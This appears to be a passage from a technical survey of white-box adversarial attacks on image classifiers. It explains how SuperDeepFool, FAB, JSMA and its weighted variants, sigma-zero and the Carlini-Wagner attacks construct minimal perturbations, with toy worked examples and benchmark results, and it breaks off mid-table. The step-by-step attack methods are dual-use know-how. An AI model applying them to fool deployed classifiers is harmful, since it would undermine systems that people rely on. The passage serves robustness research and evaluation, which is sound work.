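SuperDeepFool corrects the direction. It runs DeepFool until the label changes, computes the gradient at that point and projects the whole perturbation onto the gradient's direction. If this restores the original label, it repeats the process. Finally, it searches along the line back to the original picture for the point where the label changes. In the example, the gradient at (0.4, 0.2) gives the direction (2, 3), and the final search along that direction gives a perturbation of length 0.326, almost the minimum.

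The improvement on real networks is larger:

| Network | DeepFool: median L2 | DeepFool: gradients | SuperDeepFool: median L2 | SuperDeepFool: gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR10 | 0.26 | 14 | 0.09 | 25 |
| ViT-B-16, CIFAR10 | 0.29 | 19 | 0.10 | 32 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.31 | 23 | 0.09 | 37 |
| Hardened ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.36 | 34 | 0.80 | 49 |

On the three ordinary networks, DeepFool's median perturbation was about three times as long as SuperDeepFool's. The perturbation's direction seems to matter more to its length than the overshoot does. In a separate test on WRN-28-10, adding the final search to DeepFool reduced its median perturbation only from 0.19 to 0.16, while SuperDeepFool reached 0.10 without that search.

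Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also used SuperDeepFool examples for adversarial training. They fine-tuned a CIFAR10 network on these examples and compared it with a network that another team had trained on examples from DDN, a different minimum-norm attack. The median distance to the boundary, measured with SuperDeepFool, was 1.01 for their network and 0.73 for the other. Under AutoAttack, their network's advantage was 5.0 and 6.7 percentage points at L2 budgets of 0.3 and 0.4, but only 0.6 and 2.2 points at 0.5 and 0.6.

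### Other successors

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) presents the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which uses DeepFool's linearised boundaries but biases the search towards the original picture. FAB projects both the current picture and the original onto the same estimated boundary, keeping pixel values within their allowed range, and continues from a point between the two projections. When the label changes, it moves the picture a tenth of the way back to the original and keeps searching. It can also restart from random points.

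Croce and Hein tested attacks including DeepFool and FAB on six MNIST and CIFAR10 models at five L2 budgets each. The models' average accuracy was 56.1% under DeepFool and 36.4% under FAB with ten restarts. For one model and budget, accuracy was 91.4 percentage points higher under DeepFool than under the best attack, so testing with DeepFool alone could make a very fragile model look robust.

*AttackBench* reports similar results. Cinà and colleagues score each attack by how close its perturbations come in size to the smallest that any attack in their benchmark found, where 100% is a perfect match. On CIFAR10, the Foolbox library's version of DeepFool scored 40.6% for L2 and 46.8% for L∞, while the best L2 attack scored 92.9%. DeepFool used only about a quarter of the 2,000 passes it was allowed in L2, because it stops as soon as the image is misclassified.

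*Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) introduced the boundary projection attack, which reaches the boundary quickly, like DeepFool, but then moves along it to shorten the perturbation.

To bound the error in the estimated distance, Brau and colleagues fix the direction of the gradient at the original picture for each rival class and search along that line for the boundary. They prove that the distance they find is close to the true minimum if the picture is near enough to the boundary and the classifier is smooth enough. For real networks, though, they had to estimate from experiments how near the picture must be.

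## How does JSMA choose which pixels to change?

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. JSMA aims for a small L0 size, which means it tries to change as few pixels as possible, though it may change each of them a great deal. The attack is targeted. At each step it scores the pixels by how well changing them would move the picture towards a chosen wrong class, changes the best ones and scores the rest again.

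### The Jacobian and the saliency score

The Jacobian is a table of the input gradients of all the class scores, with one row per class and one column per pixel, so it has 10 × 784 entries for an MNIST network. The loss gradient that FGSM uses combines these rows into one by averaging them, weighted by the classes' probabilities, and subtracting the row of the correct class. The combined row doesn't show which class scores a change to a pixel would raise and which it would lower. JSMA keeps the rows separate, which takes more computation because each backward pass yields only one row.

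For a target class t, the attack computes two numbers for each pixel i:

αᵢ = ∂Z_t/∂xᵢ
βᵢ = the sum of ∂Z_j/∂xᵢ over all the other classes j

The pixel's saliency is then

Sᵢ = 0 if αᵢ < 0 or βᵢ > 0
Sᵢ = αᵢ · |βᵢ| otherwise

The condition on α rejects pixels whose brightening would lower the target's score. The condition on β rejects pixels whose brightening would raise the combined score of the other classes. The product then ranks the remaining pixels by how much they raise the target's score and lower the combined score of the others. To darken pixels instead, the attacker reverses both conditions.

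Here is the calculation for the four-pixel classifier, with B as the target:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row for A | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Row for B, which is α | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row for C | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C added, which is β | −2 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| Saliency | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first pixel scores highest. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 gives logits of 0 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C, so changing this one pixel changes the label to B. The perturbation has an L2 size of 0.5, more than twice DeepFool's 0.204.

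### The loop

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current picture.
2. Find the pixels with the highest saliency.
3. Change them by a fixed amount θ.
4. Drop any pixel that has reached 0 or 1 from the search.
5. Stop if the network now outputs the target class, if the attack has reached its limit on changed pixels, or if no pixels are left to search. Otherwise, start again.

Papernot and colleagues set θ to 1, which turns each chosen pixel fully white in one step. Smaller steps made the attack change more pixels. At this setting, JSMA removes each pixel from the search right after changing it, so it never reverses a poor choice.

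### Why JSMA searches for pairs

Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack looks for pairs. It adds up the α values of two pixels, adds up their β values and applies the same test to the sums. Papernot and colleagues give an example:

| | α | β | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel p | 5 | 0.1 | Rejected, because β is positive |
| Pixel q | −0.5 | −6 | Rejected, because α is negative |
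| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 | Accepted, with a saliency of 26.55 |

Pixel p strongly helps the target but slightly helps the other classes too. Pixel q makes up for that.

In the four-pixel classifier, pixels 1 and 2 are the best pair, with a saliency of 3 × 4 = 12. Raising both to 1 also changes the label to B, but changing one pixel was enough.

The pair search also takes a lot of computation. A picture with n values has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the attack must search them again at every step. That is about 307,000 pairs for MNIST, 4.7 million for CIFAR10 and 36 billion for a 299 × 299 ImageNet picture. The search was too large for Carlini and Wagner to run JSMA on ImageNet. When they removed the pair search, the success rate fell sharply, so they recorded JSMA as failing on every ImageNet picture. Because that 0% success rate is due to the size of the search, it is weak evidence of how well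 ImageNet networks resist sparse changes.

### Results on MNIST

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on LeNet, a small convolutional network, with 30,000 MNIST digits. They tried to turn each digit into each of the nine others, for a total of 270,000 attempts, changing at most 14.5% of the pixels. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of attempts. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784, and each attempt took less than a second.

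The digits 1 and 7 were the hardest targets, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy, probably because the attack could only brighten pixels. MNIST digits are light strokes on a dark background, so brightening can add strokes to a 1 but cannot remove any from an 8.

A version that darkens pixels succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts, changing 3.62% of the pixels on average. Papernot and colleagues suggest that darkening removes information the network needs to recognise any digit. The attack also can change far fewer pixels, since most of an MNIST image is already black.

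The 14.5% limit was close to the amount of change people tolerate. In a test with 184 participants, they correctly named about 90% of the altered digits when the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% when it had changed more. Other participants correctly named 95.3% of unaltered digits.

JSMA's success rate depends heavily on the network, even on the same dataset. In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020), Combey, Loison and colleagues ran JSMA with the same limit on a LeNet that was slightly more accurate than the original, and it succeeded 87.34% of the time. On a second, less accurate LeNet, the rate was 96.7%, close to the figure from 2015.

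### Logits or probabilities

The saliency formula can use either the logits (which Carlini and Wagner call JSMA-Z) or the softmax probabilities (JSMA-F). Papernot and colleagues used the logits in 2015 because softmax can make the derivatives extreme. They switched to the probabilities in later work on defending networks.

A drawback of using logits is that JSMA-Z gives every rival class equal weight, however unlikely the class is. Suppose that changing a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15. JSMA-Z rejects the pixel, even though the least likely class may still have almost no chance of becoming the label. The same happens with the fourth pixel of the example classifier. Raising it narrows A's lead over B, but its saliency is zero because it also raises the logit of C, the least likely class.

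JSMA-F would accept that pixel. Probabilities add up to 1, so any increase in the target's probability lowers the total for the other classes by the same amount. β therefore equals −α for every pixel, and the saliency is α². The best pair is then the two pixels with the largest α, which a program could find by ranking single pixels instead of comparing billions of pairs.

JSMA-F has a different weakness. When a network is extremely confident, its probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1 and their derivatives are nearly zero. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks, makes them this confident. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, found that JSMA-F fooled a distilled MNIST network on 0.1% of pictures, while JSMA-Z fooled it on every picture when brightening pixels. Carlini and Wagner had reported that JSMA-Z also failed on distilled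 networks, and Wiyatno and Xu note the disagreement without explaining it.

### Weighting the classes

Combey and colleagues combined the two versions. Their weighted JSMA (WJSMA) uses the derivatives of the logits but multiplies each rival's derivative by that rival's probability:

βᵢ = the sum of F_j · ∂Z_j/∂xᵢ over all the other classes j

In the four-pixel example, the saliencies change from 4, 2, 1 and 0 to about 2.66, 0.76, 0.67 and 0. Pixels 2 and 3 narrow A's lead over B equally fast, and their saliencies are now nearly equal. Ordinary JSMA gave pixel 2 twice the saliency of pixel 3 because changing pixel 2 also lowers C, which hardly matters.

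Another version, Taylor JSMA (TJSMA), also multiplies each derivative by 1 − xᵢ, which is how far the pixel can still rise. A pixel at 0.95 may have a large derivative, but the attack can raise it by only 0.05.

Combey and colleagues tested all three attacks on every wrong class for each correctly classified test picture. They let each attack make the same number of steps on both datasets, which allowed it to change about 112 values:

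| Attack | MNIST: success | MNIST: values changed | CIFAR10: success | CIFAR10: values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.3% | 44.6 | 84.9% | 46.1 |
| WJSMA | 97.0% | 38.1 | 95.0% | 38.8 |
| TJSMA | 98.7% | 35.5 | 97.0% | 37.5 |

The averages probably understate the improvement, because they include only successful attempts and so JSMA's average leaves out many hard cases where the other two attacks succeeded. The new versions were also faster because they needed fewer steps. For 1,000 MNIST pictures attacked one at a time, TJSMA took 2,797 seconds and JSMA took 3,964.

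Training on JSMA examples gives limited protection. Combey and colleagues added 20,000 of them to the MNIST training set and trained a new network. JSMA's success rate fell to 77.9%, but TJSMA still succeeded in 85.1% of attempts.

### Untargeted and maximal versions

For an untargeted attack, an attacker could run JSMA once for each class and keep the best result. Wiyatno and Xu proposed two ways to avoid this. Non-targeted JSMA (NT-JSMA) looks for pixels whose change lowers the correct class's score and raises the others, and stops at any wrong label. Maximal JSMA (M-JSMA) considers every class and both brightening and darkening at each step, and makes the change with the highest saliency. It also records its changes to avoid moving a pixel back and forth.

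The table shows the average number of values each attack changed. For ordinary JSMA, Wiyatno and Xu counted only the easiest wrong class for each picture. All three attacks brightened pixels, and M-JSMA could also darken them. Every success rate was at least 99.9%.

| Attack | MNIST, probabilities | MNIST, logits | CIFAR10, probabilities | CIFAR10, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA, easiest class | 17.9 | 52.0 | 15.5 | 42.2 |
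| NT-JSMA | 18.8 | 20.0 | 18.6 | 22.6 |
| M-JSMA | 14.1 | 15.3 | 19.1 | 25.7 |

M-JSMA has the most options at each step, yet it changed the fewest values only on MNIST, not on CIFAR10. Choosing the change with the highest saliency at each step does not always lead to the fewest changes overall.

Published results for these variants conflict. A year later, Wiyatno and colleagues reported that NT-JSMA beat every targeted version on all three datasets they used. In their tests on MNIST, M-JSMA changed 14.9 pixels, but JSMA-F changed 34.8, about twice as many as in the table. Carlini and Wagner's results also contradict the table about which scores work better. For random target classes on CIFAR10, JSMA-Z changed 58 pixels on average and JSMA-F changed 110. Which version does better therefore seems to depend on the network and on how the researchers choose the target.

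Weighting also helps the untargeted attacks. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic-sign pictures, Combey and colleagues found that the Taylor version of NT-JSMA raised the success rate from 91.4% to 96.9% and cut the average number of changed values from 20.7 to 15.9. It took 660 seconds for 1,000 pictures, while NT-JSMA took 3,604.

### Sparse attacks after JSMA

JSMA builds up its set of changed pixels and never removes one, whereas the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack starts with every pixel and removes those it does not need. Newer attacks can do both. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the number of changed values with a smooth formula that gradient descent can reduce:

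δ₁²/(δ₁² + σ) + … + δₙ²/(δₙ² + σ)

With σ at 0.001, changing a value by 0.5 adds 0.996 to the total, changing it by 0.01 adds 0.09, and leaving it unchanged adds nothing. The attack divides this total by the number of values in the picture, adds a loss that reaches zero once the label is wrong, and minimises the sum. Because the formula tends to leave many tiny changes, the attack resets every change below a threshold to zero after each step. It raises the threshold while the picture fools the network and lowers it otherwise.

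σ-zero fooled ResNet-18, an ordinary ImageNet network, on every test picture. It changed a median of five values and took about 1.2 seconds per picture. The experiments did not include JSMA, and σ-zero is untargeted, so its counts are not comparable with JSMA's targeted results. But σ-zero runs easily on ImageNet, where the pair search made JSMA impractical.

Other researchers have used similar smooth formulas to limit changes to whole pixels or groups of pixels, as in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025). JSMA is still in use, for example in *ARMOR* (2026), which includes it in a set of attacks on a classifier that labels pictures as real or fake. That classifier has only two classes, so no unlikely extra classes distort the saliency score.

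More recent measurements suggest why JSMA's choice of pixels is unreliable. A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, but JSMA uses it to predict the effect of turning a pixel fully white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares such predictions with the real effect on the correct class's lead over its nearest rival. For pixels that an attack might add, the correlation was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine hardened CIFAR10 networks and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. On two of the ImageNet networks, the 0.1% of pixels with the largest predicted reductions in this lead increased it on average.

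The same paper presents Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), which uses the gradient only to suggest changes. GRS changes a fixed number of pixels and repeatedly swaps some of them for others. It picks the new pixels at random but favours those with high gradient scores, and it keeps a swap only if the loss improves. With 20 pixels to change, it left the nine hardened CIFAR10 networks with accuracies of 3.1% to 11.8%, compared with 18.8% to 37.1% under σ-zero. The fixed budget may not suit σ-zero, which is a minimum-norm attack.

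Checking each swap mattered more than any other part of GRS. When GRS kept every swap without checking, classification accuracy under attack was 11.5 to 29.2 points higher in five CIFAR10 test settings. JSMA also keeps every change, even if it doesn't move the image closer to the target class.

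## How does the Carlini-Wagner attack turn the search into an optimisation problem?

DeepFool and JSMA build a perturbation one step at a time, choosing each step without regard to the perturbation's total size. The Carlini-Wagner attack instead follows Szegedy and colleagues, who wrote a single formula whose value is low when the perturbation is small and the label is wrong, then used an optimiser to minimise it. Carlini and Wagner tested many versions of this formula to find which worked best, and produced three attacks, one each for L2, L0 and L∞.

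### From a condition to a penalty

For a chosen wrong class t, the L2 attack starts from this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² subject to the label of x + δ being t, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

As in 2013, a smoother term replaces the all-or-nothing condition on the label. Carlini and Wagner use a penalty f that is zero or less exactly when the label is t:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The Carlini-Wagner attack multiplies the penalty by c, whereas the 2013 formula multiplied the distance by c. Raising c therefore gives more weight to reaching the target class and less to keeping the perturbation short.

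The penalty is a difference between logits:

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

The inner maximum is the highest score among the other classes, and subtracting the target's score gives the gap between them. κ sets the margin by which the target's score must exceed the others. With κ = 0, the penalty shrinks as the gap closes and is zero once the target has the highest score. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out that only the distance is then left to minimise, so the optimiser shortens the perturbation. If it shortens the perturbation too much, another class overtakes the target and the penalty returns, so the picture settles at the decision boundary.

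For an untargeted attack, the penalty is the correct class's lead over its strongest rival, again with a floor of −κ.

### The attack on the four-pixel classifier

With B as the target and κ = 0, the attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(1 − (4δ₁ + 2δ₂ + 2δ₃ + δ₄), 0)

While A is ahead, the sum of the two terms is smallest at δ = (c/2) · (4, 2, 2, 1), where A's lead is 1 − 12.5c.

| c | δ | A's lead over B | L2 size |
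|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | (0.08, 0.04, 0.04, 0.02) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.08 | (0.16, 0.08, 0.08, 0.04) | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.16 | (0.16, 0.08, 0.08, 0.04) | 0 | 0.2 |

The smallest sufficient c is 0.08, and the result is the same as DeepFool's step before DeepFool lengthens it by 2%. A larger c gives the same result, because the penalty is already zero at the boundary.

With κ = 1, B's logit must exceed A's by 1. The perturbation doubles to (0.32, 0.16, 0.16, 0.08), and c must be at least 0.16.

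DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack can give different results when the boundary is curved. In the earlier two-pixel example, DeepFool's perturbation was 0.509 long, although the nearest point on the boundary was only 0.482 away. If c is at least 0.477, the Carlini-Wagner formula has its minimum at that nearest point. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack can keep reducing the distance by moving along the boundary towards the original picture.

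In a real network, the optimiser can still get stuck at a point that is better than its surroundings but not the best overall. Carlini and Wagner suggest running the attack from several random starting points, all no farther from the original image than the closest adversarial example found so far.

### Keeping pixel values valid

The optimiser also has to keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. L-BFGS, the solver of 2013, can be given such limits directly, but many other optimisers cannot. Carlini and Wagner compared three ways around this:

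- Projected descent takes a step and then clips the picture. This can confuse optimisers that use a memory of earlier steps, because the clipping moves the picture without their knowledge.
- Clipped descent lets the values leave the range but clips them inside the penalty. A value that has gone well above 1 then has no effect on the penalty, so its gradient there is zero and the optimiser gets no hint that lowering it would help.
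- A change of variable rewrites each pixel so that it cannot leave the range.

The finished L2 attack uses the change of variable:

x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so x′ always lies between 0 and 1 however the optimiser changes w. A pixel at 0.5 corresponds to w = 0, and raising it to 0.66 takes w to about 0.33. A fully black pixel would need w to be minus infinity. Carlini's (2016) implementation, *l2_attack.py*, avoids this by first pulling all values very slightly towards grey, which gives a black pixel a w of about −7.6.

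The attack minimises the formula with Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each variable by the size of its recent gradients. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took longer. In 92% of cases, Adam came within 5% of its best result in 1,000 steps, though Carlini and Wagner ran it for 10,000.

### Searching for c

The best c differs greatly between pictures. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) ran the attack on MNIST and found that the best values ranged from about 0.0005 (2⁻¹¹) to 32 (2⁵). Networks hardened by adversarial training often needed a higher c.

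The attack therefore tries several values of c for each picture. Carlini's program starts at 0.001 and multiplies c by ten until the attack succeeds. It then repeatedly bisects the gap between the largest c that failed and the smallest that worked. For the four-pixel classifier, 0.001 and 0.01 fail and 0.1 succeeds. The program then tries 0.055, 0.0775, 0.0888, 0.0831, 0.0803 and 0.0789, which uses up its nine attempts. The smallest value that works, 0.0803, is close to the true limit of 0.08. Each attempt starts again from the original picture, and the program returns the shortest successful perturbation from any step of any attempt.

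In the four-pixel example, any c above the limit would work. On a real network, a large c makes the early steps follow whichever direction lowers the penalty fastest, however much that changes the picture. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but with larger perturbations. The smallest c that works is not always the best, but it gave a perturbation within 5% of the best c's result in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%.

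### Rounding to real pixel values

An 8-bit image file stores only 256 levels per value, so the attack rounds its result at the end. Rounding can undo the attack, because the altered picture is at the boundary. In the four-pixel example, the altered values round to 168, 148, 148 and 138 on the 0 to 255 scale, which puts A ahead again by 0.002. Raising any one of the four values by a single level puts B ahead.

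When rounding pixel values to whole levels undoes the attack, Carlini and Wagner repair the image with a greedy search that changes one value at a time by one level. This search never failed in their tests. Rounding rarely matters for FGSM at a budget such as 0.1, because the perturbation is much larger than the rounding error.

### Seven penalties compared

Many formulas are zero or less exactly when the classifier picks the target class. Carlini and Wagner tested seven of them on 1,000 random MNIST instances. They tried 20 values of c for each instance and ran 10,000 steps of Adam for each value. The table shows the results with the tanh change of variable. "Smoothed" means a gradual curve replaces the sharp corner at zero.

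| Penalty | Easiest class: mean L2 | Easiest class: success | Random class: mean L2 | Random class: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.46 | 100% | 4.35 | 100% |
| Gap in probability | 4.55 | 80% | 3.22 | 44% |
| Gap in probability, smoothed | 4.54 | 77% | 3.47 | 44% |
| Target's shortfall from a probability of 0.5 | 5.01 | 86% | 4.03 | 55% |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 1.97 | 100% | 3.58 | 100% |
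| Gap in logits | 1.94 | 100% | 3.47 | 100% |
| Gap in logits, smoothed | 1.96 | 100% | 3.53 | 100% |

The averages include only successful attacks, so the figures for random classes are too favourable to the three penalties that failed on about half the instances, presumably the harder half. For the easiest class, the worst penalty's perturbations were 2.6 times as long as the best one's. The ratios were 3.0 and 3.9 with the other two ways of limiting pixel values, and Carlini and Wagner summarise the difference as a factor of three.

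The way of limiting pixel values mattered much less. These are the mean L2 sizes for the gap in logits, which always succeeded:

| Method | Easiest class | Random class | Hardest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of variable | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |
| Clipped descent | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |
| Projected descent | 1.95 | 3.41 | 5.89 |

Projected descent did slightly better than the tanh change of variable on random and hard classes, so the test is good evidence for the logit penalty but not for tanh. The sizes are larger than the paper reports for the finished attack on MNIST, so they are useful mainly for comparison with each other.

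### Why probabilities make a poor penalty

The penalties differ in how their gradients change on the way to the boundary. For 1,000 MNIST and 1,000 CIFAR10 pictures, Carlini and Wagner followed the target's logit along the straight line from the original picture to its adversarial version. The logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The gradient of a penalty on logits therefore stays about the same size along the line, so a single value of c can balance the penalty against the distance.

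Softmax bends that straight line into an S-shaped curve. If there are only two classes and the target is 14 logits behind, the target's probability is about 0.0000008, and closing the gap by a small amount raises it by less than a millionth of that amount. At the boundary, the same change has about 300,000 times the effect. In real networks, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about one millionth near the original picture and one half at the closest adversarial example.

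No single c works well throughout the search. At first, c must be enormous for the optimiser to change the image at all, and it averaged a million for the penalty based on a probability of 0.5. Once the image has changed a little, the gradient grows, and the same c makes the penalty far outweigh the distance. The optimiser then moves quickly towards the target class and ends up far from the original image.

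Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven, although three others failed far more often, and they explain its poor result in the same way. The explanation fits the cross-entropy of the correct class, which an untargeted attacker tries to raise. If the network gives that class a probability close to 1, the loss starts close to zero with a tiny gradient. Rony and colleagues note that the loss can grow by several orders of magnitude during the search.

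That explanation does not fit the cross-entropy of the target class, because taking the logarithm cancels the tiny factor and makes the gradient large from the start. The table also includes a penalty based on the logarithm of the target's probability, which did almost as well as the gap in logits. As printed, its formula takes the logarithm of a negative number. If this is a misprint, the penalty is the same as the cross-entropy loss apart from a constant. The printed formulas do not show which version the cross-entropy row used.

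The target's cross-entropy has a milder drawback. It never reaches zero, so it still favours a larger perturbation after the target class has the highest score. In the four-pixel example with C left out, c = 0.16 takes the picture exactly to the boundary. Doubling c lengthens the perturbation from 0.20 to 0.30, whereas with the logit penalty it would stay at 0.20.

Many classifiers output probabilities, and an attacker may accidentally put these into the formula instead of logits. The formula then measures the gap in probability, an objective that succeeded for only 44% of random targets. A check in *l0_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016) guards against this by stopping the program if the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

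### The confidence parameter κ

An adversarial example that barely crosses one network's decision boundary may not cross another's. Raising κ makes the attack continue until the target class is well ahead of the others, which requires a larger perturbation.

Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, and used one to attack the other. The transfer rate rose steadily as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. When they trained the second network with defensive distillation, the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40.

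These values of κ do not carry over to other networks. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten would leave every label the same, but a lead of 20 would then be equivalent to a lead of only 2 in the original network. An attacker has to choose κ according to the typical size of the target network's logits.

### The L0 attack: freezing the least useful pixels

Gradient descent cannot minimise an L0 size directly. The number of changed pixels stays the same when a changed pixel moves a little further, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Carlini and Wagner use the L2 attack to decide which pixels the perturbation can do without:

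1. Run the L2 attack on the pixels that are still free to change.
2. For each pixel, multiply its change by the penalty's gradient at the altered picture. This estimates how much the pixel contributes to the wrong label.
3. Return the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and freeze it.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, then return the last success.

Here is the attack on the four-pixel classifier, with B as the target:

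| Free pixels | δ | Contributions | Frozen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | (0.16, 0.08, 0.08, 0.04) | 0.64, 0.16, 0.16, 0.04 | Pixel 4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | (0.167, 0.083, 0.083, 0) | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | Pixel 3 (tied with 2) |
| 1, 2 | (0.2, 0.1, 0, 0) | 0.8, 0.2 | Pixel 2 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | None left |

Like JSMA, the attack ends with one changed pixel, but it raises that pixel by 0.25 instead of 0.5. As the attack drops pixels, the L2 size of the change grows from 0.20 to 0.25 because the remaining pixels have to change more.

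When Carlini and Wagner ignored the gradient in the second step and froze the pixels with the smallest changes, the attack ended up changing 1.5 times as many pixels. Even with the gradient, the attack may not find the smallest possible set of pixels, because it never unfreezes a pixel.

Running a full L2 attack for every frozen pixel would be slow, so the L0 attack takes shortcuts. It starts each round from the previous round's solution. It also begins with a very small c and doubles it after each failure, without bisecting. Carlini's program can freeze several pixels in a round, up to nine when all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit have changed. With these shortcuts, the L0 attack is about as fast as the L2 attack on MNIST and CIFAR10, but much slower on ImageNet.

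### The L∞ attack: a shrinking threshold

The L∞ size causes a different problem, because it depends only on the largest change. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499. The L∞ size penalises the first change but not the second. On the next step the second may become the largest, and then the first can grow again. Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent swung back and forth like this and made little progress.

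They therefore penalise every change above a threshold τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + the sum of max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0) over all values i

All the large changes now shrink together. The threshold τ starts at 1. If the attack finds an adversarial example with every change below τ, it reduces τ by 10% and continues from that solution. Otherwise, it doubles c and tries again, up to a fixed limit.

For the four-pixel classifier, the smallest successful perturbation has an L∞ size of 1/9, or about 0.111. The attack lowers its threshold from 1 to 0.9, 0.81 and so on. It can still succeed at 0.122 but not at the next value, 0.109. It therefore returns a perturbation that changes no pixel by more than 0.122, so its L∞ size is at most 9% above the minimum.

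### Computing cost

Carlini and Wagner estimated that their L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though none took longer than a few minutes per image. That is fast enough for an attacker but much too slow for adversarial training.

Rony and colleagues measured the effect of cutting the number of steps. They ran untargeted L2 attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset, using one graphics card. The full attack tried nine values of c with up to 10,000 steps each. The two short versions had 100 steps in total, and the researchers tuned their learning rate and starting c for each dataset for a fair comparison.

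| Dataset | Values of c × steps | Success | Median L2 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 1.41 | 14 min |
| MNIST | 4 × 25 | 100% | 1.74 | 2 s |
| MNIST | 1 × 100 | 99.4% | 1.64 | 2 s |
| CIFAR10 | 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 0.145 | 30 min |
| CIFAR10 | 4 × 25 | 100% | 0.154 | 3 s |
| CIFAR10 | 1 × 100 | 99.8% | 0.162 | 5 s |
| ImageNet | 9 × 10,000 | 100% | 0.40 | 35 h |
| ImageNet | 4 × 25 | 100% | 1.34 | 6 min |
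| ImageNet | 1 × 100 | 100% | 0.96 | 5 min |

On CIFAR10 the short versions did almost as well as the full attack, but on ImageNet their perturbations were 2.4 and 3.4 times as long. Success rates didn't reflect this difference, because almost every attack still succeeded. In targeted attacks on the hardest target class on MNIST, however, the full attack always succeeded, while the version with four values of c succeeded 69.9% of the time and the one with a single c only 31.7%.

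Software libraries often default to a short search. ARES tries four values of c with 200 steps each. The torchattacks library takes 50 steps with c fixed at 1 because, according to its documentation, searching for c would take too long. It also converts pixels to w without first moving them towards grey, so w starts at plus or minus infinity for a fully white or black pixel. The gradient there is zero, so the attack can never change these pixels, which make up most of an MNIST image. Even in Carlini's program, where w starts at −7.6 for a black pixel, Adam needs hundreds of steps at the default learning rate of 0.01 to brighten the pixel noticeably.

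Cinà and colleagues compared five libraries' versions of the L2 attack on CIFAR10. Their limit of 2,000 passes allows about 1,000 steps, including the search for c. As before, a score of 100% would mean matching the smallest perturbations that any attack found.

| Library | Undefended network | Hardened network |
|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| Foolbox | 95.8% | 94.4% |
| CleverHans | 95.5% | 95.5% |
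| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 84.8% | 68.8% |
| torchattacks | 65.3% | 84.4% |

On these two networks, about 1,000 steps were enough for a good implementation. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox version computes the gradients of the two logits separately, so each step takes two backward passes instead of one. It also replaces Adam with gradient descent and searches for a good step length by repeated halving and doubling, according to *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018). On the hardened network, it fooled the classifier on only 61.2% of pictures, and the torchattacks version did so on 72.9%. A researcher who used either version could easily mistake the attack's failures for robustness.

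More steps may not always be enough. On a network trained with a certified defence, which is designed to make robustness provable, none of the five versions scored above 61%, while the best attack scored 88.7%.

Rony and colleagues' attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), does not search for c. It follows the direction of the cross-entropy gradient and ignores its length, so it does not matter that the gradient starts out tiny. After each step, DDN rescales the whole perturbation to a set length, which is 5% shorter than before if the picture already fools the network and 5% longer if it does not. On MNIST, 100 steps of DDN gave a median L2 size of 1.45, close to the full Carlini-Wagner attack's 1.41, and took 1.5 seconds for all 1,000 pictures.

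## Which of the four white-box attacks is strongest?

Which attack is strongest depends on whether strength means fooling a model on most images within a fixed limit on the size of the change, succeeding with very small changes, reliably producing a chosen class, or needing little computation. FGSM needs the least computation, but its single step often fails to produce a chosen class. DeepFool finds fairly small changes, but its usual form cannot target a chosen class.

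The norm matters too. Here are the changes with which each attack turns the label of the four-pixel picture from A to B:

| Attack | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 4 | 0.222 | 0.111 |
| DeepFool | 4 | 0.204 | 0.163 |
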